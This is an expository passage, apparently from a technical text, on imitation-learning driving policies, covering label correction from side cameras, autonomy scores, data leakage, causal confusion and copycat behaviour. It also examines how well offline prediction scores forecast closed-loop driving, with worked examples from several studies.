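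### Imitating a car that is off-centre

A driver who stays on the road provides few examples of steering back onto it. There are several ways to create such examples. For the race track and the mountain road, Samak and colleagues recorded images from two extra cameras, one on each side of the car. In half the cases, the training program replaced the centre image with a side image and changed the label as if the car had been 0.95 metres to that side.

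Simple geometry gives the new label. Count angles as positive to the right, and let $\theta$ be the recorded steering angle. Ten metres ahead, a car pointing along $\theta$ would be $10\tan\theta$ metres to the right. A car that starts 0.95 metres to the left has to travel that much further sideways to reach the same point. The label for the left camera is therefore

$$\theta_{\text{left}} = \arctan\left(\tan\theta + \frac{0.95}{10}\right)$$

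and the label for the right camera has a minus sign in place of the plus. On a straight, where $\theta$ is zero, the correction is 5.4 degrees back towards the centre. At 25 km/h the car covers the ten metres in about 1.4 seconds. Bojarski and colleagues used the same idea at NVIDIA, with labels that would bring the car back in two seconds.

The correction treats the steering angle as the direction of travel, which is only an approximation. The side cameras capture only one size of displacement, and because they face straight ahead, their images represent errors in the car's position but not in its heading.

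The program made further random changes to the images without changing their labels. It painted four dark patches on some, to imitate shadows, and brightened or darkened others. It also shifted some images by up to 5% of their size and tilted others by up to one degree. These changes were meant to make the policy ignore such differences. Finally, the program shrank each image from 320 by 160 pixels to 64 by 64.

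### The network steers and a formula sets the speed

The network receives one image and produces one number, the steering angle. It learned by squared error, and never learned to use the pedals. A hand-written formula works them, based on the current speed $v$, the speed limit $v_{\max}$, the predicted steering $\theta$ and the largest allowed steering angle $\theta_{\max}$:

$$c = \frac{v_{\max}-v}{v_{\max}} - \frac{|\theta|}{\theta_{\max}}$$

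A positive $c$ presses the throttle and a negative $c$ presses the brake. If the limit is 25 km/h and the network outputs half of full steering, $c$ is zero at 12.5 km/h and negative at any higher speed, so the car slows down for bends without having learned to. $c$ is also zero when the car is stationary at full steering, so a car that stopped in that position would not start moving again.

Slowing down makes steering easier for the network, because the car travels less far between corrections. The test results therefore reflect both the learned steering and the speed formula. In the basic test, Samak and colleagues also lowered the speed limit from the 30 km/h used during recording to 25 km/h.

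### Six seconds per intervention

The paper's main result is a *degree of autonomy*, which takes over NVIDIA's score. If someone has to intervene $n$ times in a lap that lasts $T$ seconds, the score is

$$\eta = \left(1 - \frac{6n}{T}\right)\times 100\%$$

NVIDIA estimated that a person in a real car would need six seconds to take over, recentre the car and hand back control. In a simulator, every intervention counts as six seconds, so $\eta$ depends only on how often interventions happen. For example, one intervention every ten minutes gives an $\eta$ of 99%.

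The mountain policy scored 72.89% for autonomy when it drove the road in reverse, which probably makes it sound more autonomous than it was. The other 27.11% of the lap was counted as intervention time, at 6 seconds per intervention. That works out to one intervention every 22 seconds, or at most 154 metres of road at 25 km/h.

A wheel on the verge counts the same in the score as a head-on crash. The score also depends on what counts as an intervention, which the paper doesn't define. Toromanoff and colleagues measured their one-metre limit from the human driver's path, whereas NVIDIA had measured from the lane centre. Two of these papers can therefore report the same percentage for different driving.

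### The robustness tests

Samak and colleagues changed one condition at a time. For lighting and starting angle, the table shows how far each could change from its original setting with the policy still scoring about 100%. For speed, it shows the highest limit at which the policy still scored about 100%.

| Test | Race track | Mountain road | Cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
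| 20, 10 or 0 cones, in new positions | not tested | not tested | about 100% |
| Light intensity (candela) | −0.4 to +0.1 | −0.2 to +0.9 | −0.6 to +1.0 |
| Light direction | −14° to +1° | −2° to +4° | −18° to +28° |
| New starting position | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Starting angle | −35° to +15° | −25° to +25° | −55° to +40° |
| Track driven in reverse | 96.91% | 72.89% | 91.09% |
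| Highest speed limit | 40 km/h | 35 km/h | 50 km/h |

All three policies drove the unchanged track without trouble, but the road and light were the same as in training. Small changes were enough to cause failures. Turning the light by more than two degrees one way or four degrees the other lowered the mountain policy's score below about 100%, even though its training images included artificial shadows.

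The reverse test was not equally new to each policy. Half the race-track demonstrations ran in the opposite direction, so that policy had trained on reverse laps, yet it still needed an intervention about every 194 seconds. The cone policy had seen mirrored images but no reverse laps, and needed one about every 67 seconds. Only the mountain policy had seen neither, and it did far worse than the others. Samak and colleagues attribute this to the difficult terrain. The missing reverse data is at least as likely a cause, but the test can't separate the two.

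The cone policy tolerated the widest range of changes, although it had trained on a single camera, without side images. Samak and colleagues suggest that it learned the sharp manoeuvres it later needed to recover from examples of swerving round cones. If so, the drivers recorded recovery data as part of the task, because they had to steer back after each cone.

The paper's 2021 journal version adds a comparison with NVIDIA's larger PilotNet network. PilotNet was no more robust than the small network when trained with NVIDIA's method, but it was much more robust when trained with the method of Samak and colleagues. This suggests that data preparation mattered more than network size. However, the same researchers designed both the method and the tests, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any single step.

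### A close fit to the recordings

Before letting the policies drive, Samak and colleagues plotted each one's predicted steering against the human steering. The predictions changed smoothly and followed the general shape of the labels. The frames came from the training data, so the plots show how well the policies fitted examples they had already learned from. Keyboard labels jump between zero and a turn, so a policy that steers smoothly must differ from the recording on many frames, and may drive better as a result.

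The race-track policy had the lowest loss in the study, 0.0017, but Samak and colleagues judge it the least robust of the three. They explain that it had learned smooth driving and couldn't handle situations that called for sharp steering. Fitting the gentle demonstrations more closely would not have taught it to steer sharply.

The table only partly supports the paper's ranking. The race-track policy tolerated the smallest range of light intensity, but the mountain policy did worse on light direction, speed and reverse driving. The losses are hard to compare because they depend on how much steering each task requires. A policy that always predicts zero has a squared error of about 0.01 if typical steering values are 0.1, but about 0.09 if they are 0.3. The paper also doesn't make clear whether 0.0017 is a training loss or a held-out one.

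A later project by two of the researchers shows that held-out loss alone is a poor measure of how well a policy drives. For *AutoDRIVE*, an undergraduate project report, Samak and Samak (2021) recorded five laps of manual driving in a different simulator, a total of 1,699 frames. The held-out loss was 0.0173, ten times the race-track figure, but the policy still scored 100% both in simulation and on a real car at one-fourteenth scale.

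### Who the expert was

In the 2020 study, two researchers driving with a keyboard served as the expert, and the method includes no test of their skill. Their driving was good enough to train policies that could lap the unchanged tracks. But the researchers knew they were making training data, and they could see and remember more than the single 64-by-64 image the policies received.

A more skilful expert would not necessarily have made a better teacher. Zimmerlin and colleagues used a scripted expert that slowed for pedestrians still hidden behind parked cars. They adjusted it to brake later and more sharply, when the pedestrian was in plain view, so that the reason for stopping was visible to the policies trained on its driving. The expert hit pedestrians at the same rate as before, but policies trained on the new demonstrations hit about a quarter as many as those trained on the old ones.

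Samak and colleagues describe their policies as tolerant of changes in the environment, but do not claim that they are safe. They leave to future research the failure of such policies in very different surroundings and the lack of a theory for assessing their reliability. Samak and Samak write more bluntly that networks that turn sensor data directly into driving commands "cannot be theoretically guaranteed to work flawlessly all the time".

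## What action-prediction accuracy measures

Researchers score a policy's predictions by averaging over held-out frames, and the type of average determines which mistakes show up in the score. Most of the literature uses four averages, two for policies that pick a key and two for policies that output a steering value.

### Four averages

With $\hat a_i$ for the policy's most probable action on frame $i$, $a_i$ for its label and $N$ for the number of held-out frames, accuracy is

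$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

where the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Every frame counts equally, so common actions dominate the result. *Balanced accuracy* works out the share of correct frames separately for each of the $K$ possible actions, then averages the $K$ shares:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{frames labelled } k \text{ and predicted } k}{\text{frames labelled } k}$$

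For a predicted steering value $\hat s_i$ and a recorded value $s_i$, the usual choices are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat s_i - s_i| \qquad\qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat s_i - s_i)^2$$

Suppose one policy misses the recorded steering by 0.02 on each of 1,000 frames. Another is exact on 980 frames and misses by 1.0, the difference between full lock and straight ahead, on the other 20. Both have an MAE of 0.02, but the MSE is 0.0004 for the first and 0.02 for the second, fifty times as large, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Neither average depends on whether those 20 frames were scattered over the drive or made up one second of a single bend.

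### High scores without skill

In a hypothetical recording of 1,000 frames, or 50 seconds at 20 frames a second, no steering key is down on 850 frames, the left key is down on 80 and the right key on 70. A policy that never steers has an accuracy of 85%. Its balanced accuracy is 33%, the average of 100% on the frames with no steering key down, 0% on the left-key frames and 0% on the right-key frames.

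Now suppose the driver made ten left presses and ten right presses, so the key state changed 40 times. A rule that repeats whatever key was down on the previous frame is wrong only on the first frame of each press and the first frame after each release. It scores about 96% without any view of the road. Its balanced accuracy is still high, at 90%, because it correctly predicts 98% of the "no key" frames, 88% of the left frames and 86% of the right frames.

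When this rule controls the car, it repeats its own previous key. It starts with no key pressed, so it never steers. The rules with 96% and 85% accuracy therefore leave the road at the same bend.

The repeating rule's score also depends on the frame rate. If the recorder saves the same drive at 40 frames a second, there are 2,000 frames and still 40 changes, so the rule scores 98%. At 10 frames a second, it scores 92% if the recorder misses no presses. An accuracy of 95% could therefore be better than this baseline in one study and worse in another.

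It therefore helps to compare a policy with the baseline instead of with zero. A policy that scores 97% on the invented recording makes 30 mistakes, only 10 fewer than the repeating rule. Another option is to score only the 40 frames on which the key changes. The repeating rule gets none of them right. The policy that never steers gets 20 right because it matches every release, so presses and releases need separate scores. The exact frame of a press also depends partly on the driver's reaction time, so a fair test would accept a press a frame or two early or late.

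Real recordings can be far more lopsided. In *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020) counted the actions in recordings of people playing *Minecraft*, a game of gathering materials and building tools. The forward key was not pressed on 81% of frames, and the jump key was not pressed on 97%. One control, for making tools at a crafting table, had eight options and was labelled "none" on 99.96% of frames. A policy that never used this control would have 99.96% accuracy on it and 12.5% balanced accuracy, but could never make the pickaxe needed to progress in the game.

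Rarity alone did not determine which actions their network failed to learn. Making a wooden pickaxe accounted for about 0.01% of the labels, yet the network consistently gave it a probability above 50% when the player had the materials. But it rarely placed a crafting table, even when the player needed one. Hand-written code for the crafting steps raised the game scores of three trained versions by 30%, 37% and 92%. Giving rare actions more weight in training did not help, nor did discarding frames with only common actions.

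### What a high score does establish

If a policy beats both baselines on drives that were not in its training data, the recording probably works. The images and labels must at least roughly match, since no network could reliably predict labels that a bug had shuffled. The network has also learned to use some information in the inputs about what the expert did on similar frames. This is useful to know before a first closed-loop test, and if a policy can't beat "never steer", there is good reason to look for a bug.

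However, the check covers only the code that handles recordings. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to play 3D video games from recordings of people using a keyboard and mouse. Compression had slightly altered the recorded frames, but the policy received uncompressed frames during live play. The training and live programs also shrank the images with different functions, though the results looked identical to the eye. The held-out frames had been compressed and shrunk in the same way as the training frames, so the policy scored well on them even though it played poorly. The team narrowed the gap by using one shrinking function in both programs and randomly altering the training images.

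### Near-copies in the test set

Held-out frames are a fair test only if the network wasn't trained on nearly identical ones. At 20 frames a second and 8 metres per second, neighbouring frames are 0.4 metres apart and usually have the same label. If a program randomly assigns 80% of frames to training, 96% of the held-out frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A lookup program that copies this neighbour's label would score about 96% on the invented recording, again because the key changes only 40 times.

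Engineers call this *data leakage*, meaning that training gave the network information it wouldn't have in real use. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) explains that near-identical images from one sequence break the assumption that test images are independent of training images, and so can bias the score. The mistake is easy to make. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), a study of practitioners' experience, one engineer described pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another had re-split the data so often that no valid test set remained.

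Keeping each drive entirely on one side of the split prevents neighbouring, nearly identical frames from appearing in both the training and held-out sets. Kieto's split cuts each recording in two, so almost no neighbouring frames are separated, but both sets still contain frames from the same drive. Samak and colleagues split their frames at random. This does less harm than it would at 20 frames a second, because their saved frames were metres apart, but a held-out frame may well have had a close match in the training set from another lap.

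Splitting by drive doesn't solve that second problem, because two drives can cover the same road. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined this overlap in datasets for training networks to draw road maps from sensor data, and proposed splits that keep training and test locations apart. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, did the same for NAVSIMv1, a benchmark built from real driving in four cities. A model is given one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds. A short simulation then scores the plan out of 100, based on collisions, whether the car stays on the road, and how much progress it makes. In the standard split, 89.6% of test scenes are within four metres of a training scene.

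Poh and colleagues trained each model twice, once on the standard split and once on a split with separate training and test locations. They then tested both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three models with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when they had never seen the location, while a model without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. DiffusionDrive had the largest loss. Its gap was 6.9 points where a training drive in the standard split had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the standard split could also draw stretches of road that no camera could see.

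Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had found no such effect in *Driving on Memory*. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data, tested one of the same models on Pittsburgh scenes, and saw its score rise from 39.0 to 42.7. They used a newer version of the benchmark, which also renders artificial views from positions off the recorded path. When Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment on recorded scenes only, with two other models, both lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. A model without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memory of the streets can't explain the whole drop. The results may differ because of the models or the artificial views, but they give little reason to trust a score from recorded frames of familiar roads as a measure of driving on new ones.

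Someone with a keyboard and one simulated track can still choose what to test by choosing how to split the data. A random split tests whether the network can predict actions for frames that fall between training frames, and a split by lap tests it on another lap of the same track. Only a split by route tests the network on a road it hasn't seen.

Treating frames from the same drive as independent also makes a score look more certain than it is. Suppose a policy gets 90% accuracy on ten held-out laps of 200 frames each. If the 2,000 frames were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.3 points either way. If the accuracy varies from lap to lap with a standard deviation of 6 points, the interval is about 4 points either way. For this reason, Poh and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole drives.

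### Equal scores, different mistakes

Careful splitting can fix leakage, but even a clean test counts all mistakes equally. Suppose two policies control steering and pedals, and a frame counts as correct only if every key matches. If each policy is wrong on 20 of 1,000 frames, both score 98%, however serious their mistakes are.

The first policy mistakenly presses "left" on an empty straight 20 times, for a single frame each time. The parking script described earlier rounds such short presses to zero, so the car stays on its line. The second policy mistakenly holds the throttle instead of the brake for 20 frames in a row as it approaches a red light. Those frames last one second, and a car that starts at 8 metres per second covers more than 8 metres in that time, which could easily take it across the stop line.

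Balanced accuracy would distinguish these two policies if the recording contained little braking. But if the expert then held the brake during a long wait at the light, the recording would contain hundreds of easy braking frames, and the 20 that mattered would barely affect the score. Separate scores for each situation, such as approaches to red lights, are more informative. However, someone must choose the situations in advance, and the most dangerous ones may have only a handful of frames.

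Such differences arise even between policies trained almost identically. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained two policies in CARLA with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. In dense traffic, one policy ended many more test drives by hitting other vehicles, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger and ran out of time more often.

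For example, the expert might steer left around an obstacle in the middle of a wide, empty road, pressing "left" for 10 frames, nothing for 20 and "right" for 10. A policy that steers right around it just as safely presses the same keys in the opposite order. It matches the expert only on the 20 middle frames, so its accuracy is 50%. A policy that drives straight into the obstacle presses nothing throughout, so it matches the expert on the same 20 frames and also scores 50%.

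A safe policy can have a higher squared steering error than one that crashes. If the expert steers −0.3 to avoid an obstacle and the safe policy steers 0.3 to pass it on the other side, the safe policy's squared error is 0.36 on each frame of the swerve. A policy that steers 0 and hits the obstacle has a squared error of only 0.09. More demonstrations do not fix this. If half the drivers pass on each side, a policy that always picks one side has an average squared error of 0.18 during the swerve, still twice that of the policy that hits the obstacle.

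KE:SAI avoided averaged paths by training with a loss that lets the policy learn several possible paths and commit to one. This helps the policy drive, but an evaluator who scores it against a single recorded path will still mark it wrong whenever it commits to a different one.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

In all of these examples, someone could find the mistakes by looking at the individual predictions. There may be no mistakes to find when a model relies on a *shortcut cue*, an input that predicts the expert's action in the recordings without being the reason for it.

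*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the demonstrations well. The first can do so by learning to brake when the light is on, since braking lasts for many frames and the light is on for nearly all of them. But when this network drives, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so it has no cue to start braking and drives worse than the network trained with the dashboard covered.

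Testing on held-out frames can't reveal the fault, because an expert drove in those too and the light was just as reliable there. The light becomes unreliable only when the policy takes over. De Haan and colleagues call this *causal misidentification*, though most later papers use the term *causal confusion*.

They tested the idea by adding the previous action to the observation in five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, hopping with a one-legged robot, and playing the Atari games *Pong*, *Enduro* and *UpNDown*. In the Atari games, they printed the previous action as a small number in the corner of the picture. The demonstrations were synthetic, with no human players. For each task, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without the previous action.

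All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. When the networks did not receive the previous action as input, their rewards approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Networks that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In *Pong*, the network that received the previous action had a lower held-out loss but also a lower reward.

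The same pattern appears in a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, whose results de Haan and colleagues reprint. The networks drove in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* from an overhead image, and one also received the car's past positions. *Perplexity*, the first measure in the table, is a form of the logarithmic loss, and lower values are better.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
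|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with better predictions needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. The spread is wide, especially for collisions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. (A perplexity for discrete actions can't be less than 1, so these figures may be the average loss itself, but the ranking would be the same.)

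De Haan and colleagues' remedy needs either trial runs or an expert to question, in addition to the recordings. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, then let it act with different subsets and kept the subset that earned the most reward. In the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, this method found the true causes after tens of attempts. They could also ask the expert what to do in chosen states, which worked for the two simpler tasks but not for the Atari games.

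A recording of a simulator window could easily contain a cue like the number in the corner. If the window displays the current steering or brake value and the recorder saves the whole window, the network can read the expert's last command from the image. Cropping out the displayed value is a simple precaution.

The observation can also leave out something the expert used. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which cloning can match the expert's performance, and a driving example in which cloning fails because those conditions do not hold. The risk arises when the expert's inputs differ from the policy's and hidden factors affect the demonstrations. For example, if a person brakes because of something in a mirror that the camera doesn't record, the network can only learn to predict the braking from whatever the image does contain.

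### Copying the previous action

The previous action is the most important cue in keyboard data because people hold keys down for many frames. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes on every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates on every frame. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only on the first frame of acceleration. If the wait and the start last 30 seconds at 20 frames a second, its accuracy is 99.8%. When the same policy drives the car, however, it keeps repeating its own braking, so the car never moves.

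The policy can copy the last action without a record of the keys, because two consecutive images show how the car is moving, and the network can often infer the last action from that. Wen and colleagues tested for copying in six simulated robot tasks, where the experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. They hid the robots' speeds from the policies, so a policy needed two consecutive observations to work out how the robot was moving.

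To measure copying, researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. If a policy copies its own previous actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were in all six tasks. For the hopping robot, the average squared prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert's actions and 0.0011 for the policy's. Some policies for a running robot never began to move.

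Their remedy works during training. A second network tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal summary of what it has observed, and the policy learns to make that impossible. The second network also receives the current action, so the policy has no reason to discard information that the current and previous actions share. On the hopping task, the results were:

| | Held-out squared error | Reward |
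|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning, two observations | 0.00089 | 293 |
| Cloning with the second network | 0.00948 | 683 |
| Expert | not applicable | 1,780 |

Ordinary cloning had about a tenth of the prediction error of the method Wen and colleagues tested, but earned less than half the reward. The policies received joint positions instead of images, and Wen and colleagues report that the method had not yet brought a significant improvement with images.

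Removing the history to prevent the copying can make performance worse. In five of the six tasks, ordinary cloning did better with two observations than with one, despite the copying. For the running robot, the reward fell from 820 with two observations to −38 with one.

Keyboard recordings produce the same failure. In *Pixels to Play*, an earlier paper from the same group as the 2026 game study, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) trained a network on keyboard and mouse play at 20 frames a second. The policy scored well offline but played poorly until they hid its past actions. Hiding them also removed useful information. In the racing game *Need for Speed*, a player can shift into gear at any point in the countdown before a race. A policy that can't see its earlier actions can't learn that a shift becomes more likely as the countdown goes on.

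### The car that doesn't restart

The car's speed also helps predict the expert's action. If the car is stationary, the expert was probably braking a moment ago and will probably keep braking. Codevilla and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations from a scripted expert with full knowledge of the simulation. The policy received one camera image, a navigation command and the current speed. At red lights and in queues, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary on the next frame, so the network could learn to link low speed with no throttle. A policy that learns this link stops too often and has trouble starting again, which they called the *inertia problem*.

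A test drive counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. Among policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of inertia failures grew with the amount of data, and most of the best results came from the 10-hour policies. The extra hours came from the same small town and added many more ordinary moments than unusual ones, so the link between standing still and staying still remained just as strong.

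Codevilla and colleagues stopped each training run when the prediction error on a separate two-hour recording had risen three times in a row, but the policies they kept still got stuck.

As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image. This encourages the network to use visual cues that determine speed, such as a clear road or the colour of a traffic light, instead of relying on the speed reading. In the training town, the share of successful drives rose from 92% to 97% on empty streets, from 72% to 83% in regular traffic and from 28% to 42% in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to restart.

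### Does more data help?

Yue and colleagues were more hopeful about data in their 2026 game study. They recorded more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players, again at 20 frames a second, but this time let the network see its past actions. It held keys for longer before switching, as people do, and behaved more like a human than a version that saw only images. Copying of past actions was still severe when they had little data and the main network predicted the keys directly. It became much weaker with more data and a small additional network that turned the main network's output into key presses.

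They first studied the question in a toy problem based on the brake light. The network receives one signal for an obstacle, one for the brake light and three random numbers, and must decide whether to brake. Obstacles stay for several frames, so the brake light usually predicts braking. They scored each network by

$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, no light}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light, no obstacle})$$

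which is high if the network brakes for obstacles and ignores the light. Networks with more layers learned to do this faster. A network with no hidden layers made no progress, even though a correct solution of that form exists.

Researchers tested the game-playing networks by replacing some of the recorded images with images from other scenes in the same game, leaving the recorded actions unchanged, and measuring how much the predictions changed. A network that only copies actions would hardly change its predictions. The change grew with the size of the network, from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and with the amount of data, except at the smallest data size.

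This measure shows that a network uses the images, which is weaker evidence than the title suggests. A network that read the brake light from the dashboard would also react strongly to a swapped image. The measure kept rising even after networks began to overfit, when further training made their predictions on new recordings worse.

The scale of the data also limits how far the result applies to small projects. The smallest dataset had 30 million frames, or about 417 hours at 20 frames a second. The largest policy in the CARLA study was trained on 100 hours of driving, and most keyboard driving studies have far less. Variety may matter as much as quantity, since the players recorded many different games and the CARLA expert drove in one town.

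KE:SAI had far more driving data than the CARLA study but did not rely on data alone. It identified two shortcut cues in its inputs. One was the car's current speed, which predicts most of its future speed in ordinary driving. A policy that relies on this cue may brake too late when the car ahead slows down. The other was a set of target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. A policy can learn to steer towards these points even if one lies off the road.

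They withheld both cues, speed and target points, at first. In the first stage of training, the network learned to recognize the road and other road users from images. In the second, it learned to drive with access to the speed but not the target points. The third stage added three target points but hid each one 91% of the time. All three were therefore missing from about three-quarters of the examples ($0.91^3 \approx 0.75$), and in those the policy had to drive from the images. With the same amount of computing, this order worked better than supplying the target points from the start of driving training.

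Löwens and colleagues tested how well a model can score using such cues alone. They removed the view of the test scene from DrivoR, a leading driving model. Instead, they gave it its speed, acceleration and navigation command, along with stored representations of camera images from up to ten earlier drives near the same spot. These inputs could indicate the shape of the road and whether the place was usually busy, but not whether a pedestrian was crossing at that moment.

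This blind model scored 91.1 out of 100 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 for the original model with cameras. Given only the car's motion and the command, it scored 72.9. When the blind model stopped correctly at a red light or a crosswalk, the car was usually already braking at the start of the scene because the human driver had seen the reason to stop, so the model only had to keep braking for four seconds. It also avoided some collisions by driving more cautiously than the original.

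Löwens and colleagues then tested both models on 14 scenes in another simulator. When the models planned once from the recorded starting point, the blind model scored 87.1 and the original scored 86.6. When each model kept driving from wherever its own actions had taken it, the blind model's score fell to 72.3, while the original scored 88.2.

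## Whether prediction scores forecast driving performance

Löwens and colleagues found a model that drove poorly despite a good open-loop score, but a single case can't show how well such scores predict driving in general. Finding out requires scoring the predictions of many policies, letting each policy drive, and comparing the two sets of results.

Researchers usually express the agreement between prediction scores and driving results as a correlation coefficient. It is 1 or −1 if the results lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against the scores, and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in driving results that a straight-line forecast from the scores accounts for. A *rank correlation* uses only the order of the policies from best to worst.

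### Forty-five steering networks

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA. A script with exact knowledge of the map and traffic supplied the demonstrations and worked the pedals for the networks. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving. The researchers saved each network at 11 points during training, scored every saved version on recorded driving, and tested it on 25 trips in traffic.

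Their main analysis covers trips in an unfamiliar town and weather, and includes only the half of the saved versions with the best prediction scores. The table gives the correlation between each type of prediction error and the share of trips completed, omitting the minus sign.

| Prediction error | Held-out recording | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Forward camera, ordinary driving | 0.39 |
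| Mean absolute error | Forward camera, ordinary driving | 0.61 |
| Relative error above a threshold | Forward camera, ordinary driving | 0.64 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Forward camera, ordinary driving | 0.65 |
| Mean squared error | Forward camera, steering disturbed at times | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | Forward and side cameras | 0.77 |

The usual measure, squared error on ordinary driving, was the worst predictor of driving success. Its correlation with success had a magnitude of 0.39, so it accounted for about 15% of the variation.

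The error in choosing left, straight or right is the closest to keyboard accuracy. With a threshold $\sigma$, it sorts each steering value $s$ into one of three classes:

$$Q(s) = \begin{cases} -1 & s < -\sigma \\ 0 & -\sigma \le s < \sigma \\ 1 & s \ge \sigma \end{cases}$$

The error is the share of frames on which the network's steering class differs from the expert's. For a policy with three steering choices, this equals one minus the action-prediction accuracy. Codevilla and colleagues also tried weighting errors more heavily at high speed, and summing errors over several steps so that a steady pull to one side would count for more than jitter that cancels out. Neither change improved on the plain absolute error.

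Changing the test recordings improved the forecast of driving performance more than changing the error formula did. The side cameras faced 30 degrees left and right, so their images resembled the view from a car that had turned off course. A low error on those images is evidence that the network can steer back, an ability that ordinary recordings hardly test.

The researchers also checked whether the scores could help choose training settings. They compared networks that differed in one setting at a time, for six settings in each of two towns. The network with the lowest squared error drove best in 6 of the 12 comparisons. Random picks would have been right about five times, given the number of options and the ties. Relative error counts the frames where the prediction misses the label by at least a tenth of the label's size, and the network with the lowest relative error drove best in 10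 comparisons.

A policy with a very high relative error can still drive well. One network completed 96% of its trips in the familiar town, although its steering differed from the expert's value by 10% or more on 89% of frames. When the expert's value is near zero, 10% of it is a tiny margin, so harmless differences count as errors.

Two networks had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The crashing network's largest error lasted only a moment, so it barely changed its average error.

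Some of the weakness in these correlations comes from the study's design. Leaving out the worst half of the networks narrows the range of scores, which usually lowers a correlation. A success rate from 25 trips is also imprecise, with a standard error of 10 percentage points for a network that truly succeeds half the time. Measures of driving also don't fully agree with one another. The success rate correlated at 0.77 with the distance between infractions, no higher than its correlation with squared error when the side cameras were included.

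### Parking with nearly equal losses

Gao and colleagues provide a test with demonstrations that a human driver recorded using an Xbox controller. The policy controlled the steering, pedals and gear to park in a CARLA car park. They trained it on routes into the even-numbered slots and tested it six times on each of the 16 odd-numbered ones. An attempt succeeded if the car stopped within 0.6 metres of the slot's centre sideways and 1 metre lengthways, and within 10 degrees of the correct heading.

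The team made five versions of the dataset. This table shows the most successful network from each, before a later change to the speed limit.

| Version | Training routes | Held-out routes | Main change | Held-out loss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 96 | 32 | One arrangement of parked cars per slot | 0.706 | 44.8% |
| 1B | 192 | 64 | A second arrangement per slot | 0.695 | 71.9% |
| 1C | 216 | 72 | Routes into shaded slots | 0.764 | 77.1% |
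| 2A | 192 | 64 | New parking technique, many more arrangements | 0.955 | 63.5% |
| 2B | 248 | 104 | Fewer arrangements, more routes in each | 0.809 | 77.1% |

The versions' losses aren't directly comparable because each comes from that version's own held-out routes. The routes in 1C include shaded slots that 1B lacks, and those in 2A cover many more scenes. For the last two versions, the driver also stopped closer to the slot and reversed with the steering at its limit, which changed the labels. So although version 2B has a higher loss and a much higher success rate than version 1A, this doesn't mean that worse predictions led to better parking. To compare the losses, the team would have needed to score all the networks on the same recordings.

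The six networks trained on version 1B did share a held-out set. They differed only in training time and *learning rate*, which controls how much the training program adjusts the parameters at each step.

| Learning rate | Passes through the data | Held-out loss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 115 | 0.737 | 57.3% |
| 0.0001 | 155 | 0.725 | 65.6% |
| 0.000075 | 155 | 0.700 | 65.6% |
| 0.000075 | 195 | 0.695 | 71.9% |
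| 0.00005 | 155 | 0.721 | 50.0% |
| 0.00005 | 200 | 0.720 | 51.0% |

The networks with losses of 0.725 and 0.721 had almost the same score, yet one parked successfully 63 times in 96 attempts and the other only 48 times. The one with the slightly better loss did worse. To see whether luck could explain the gap, suppose both had the same true success rate, estimated from all 192 attempts as 57.8%. The gap divided by its standard error is then

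$$z = \frac{0.656 - 0.500}{\sqrt{0.578 \times 0.422 \times \left(\frac{1}{96}+\frac{1}{96}\right)}} \approx 2.2$$

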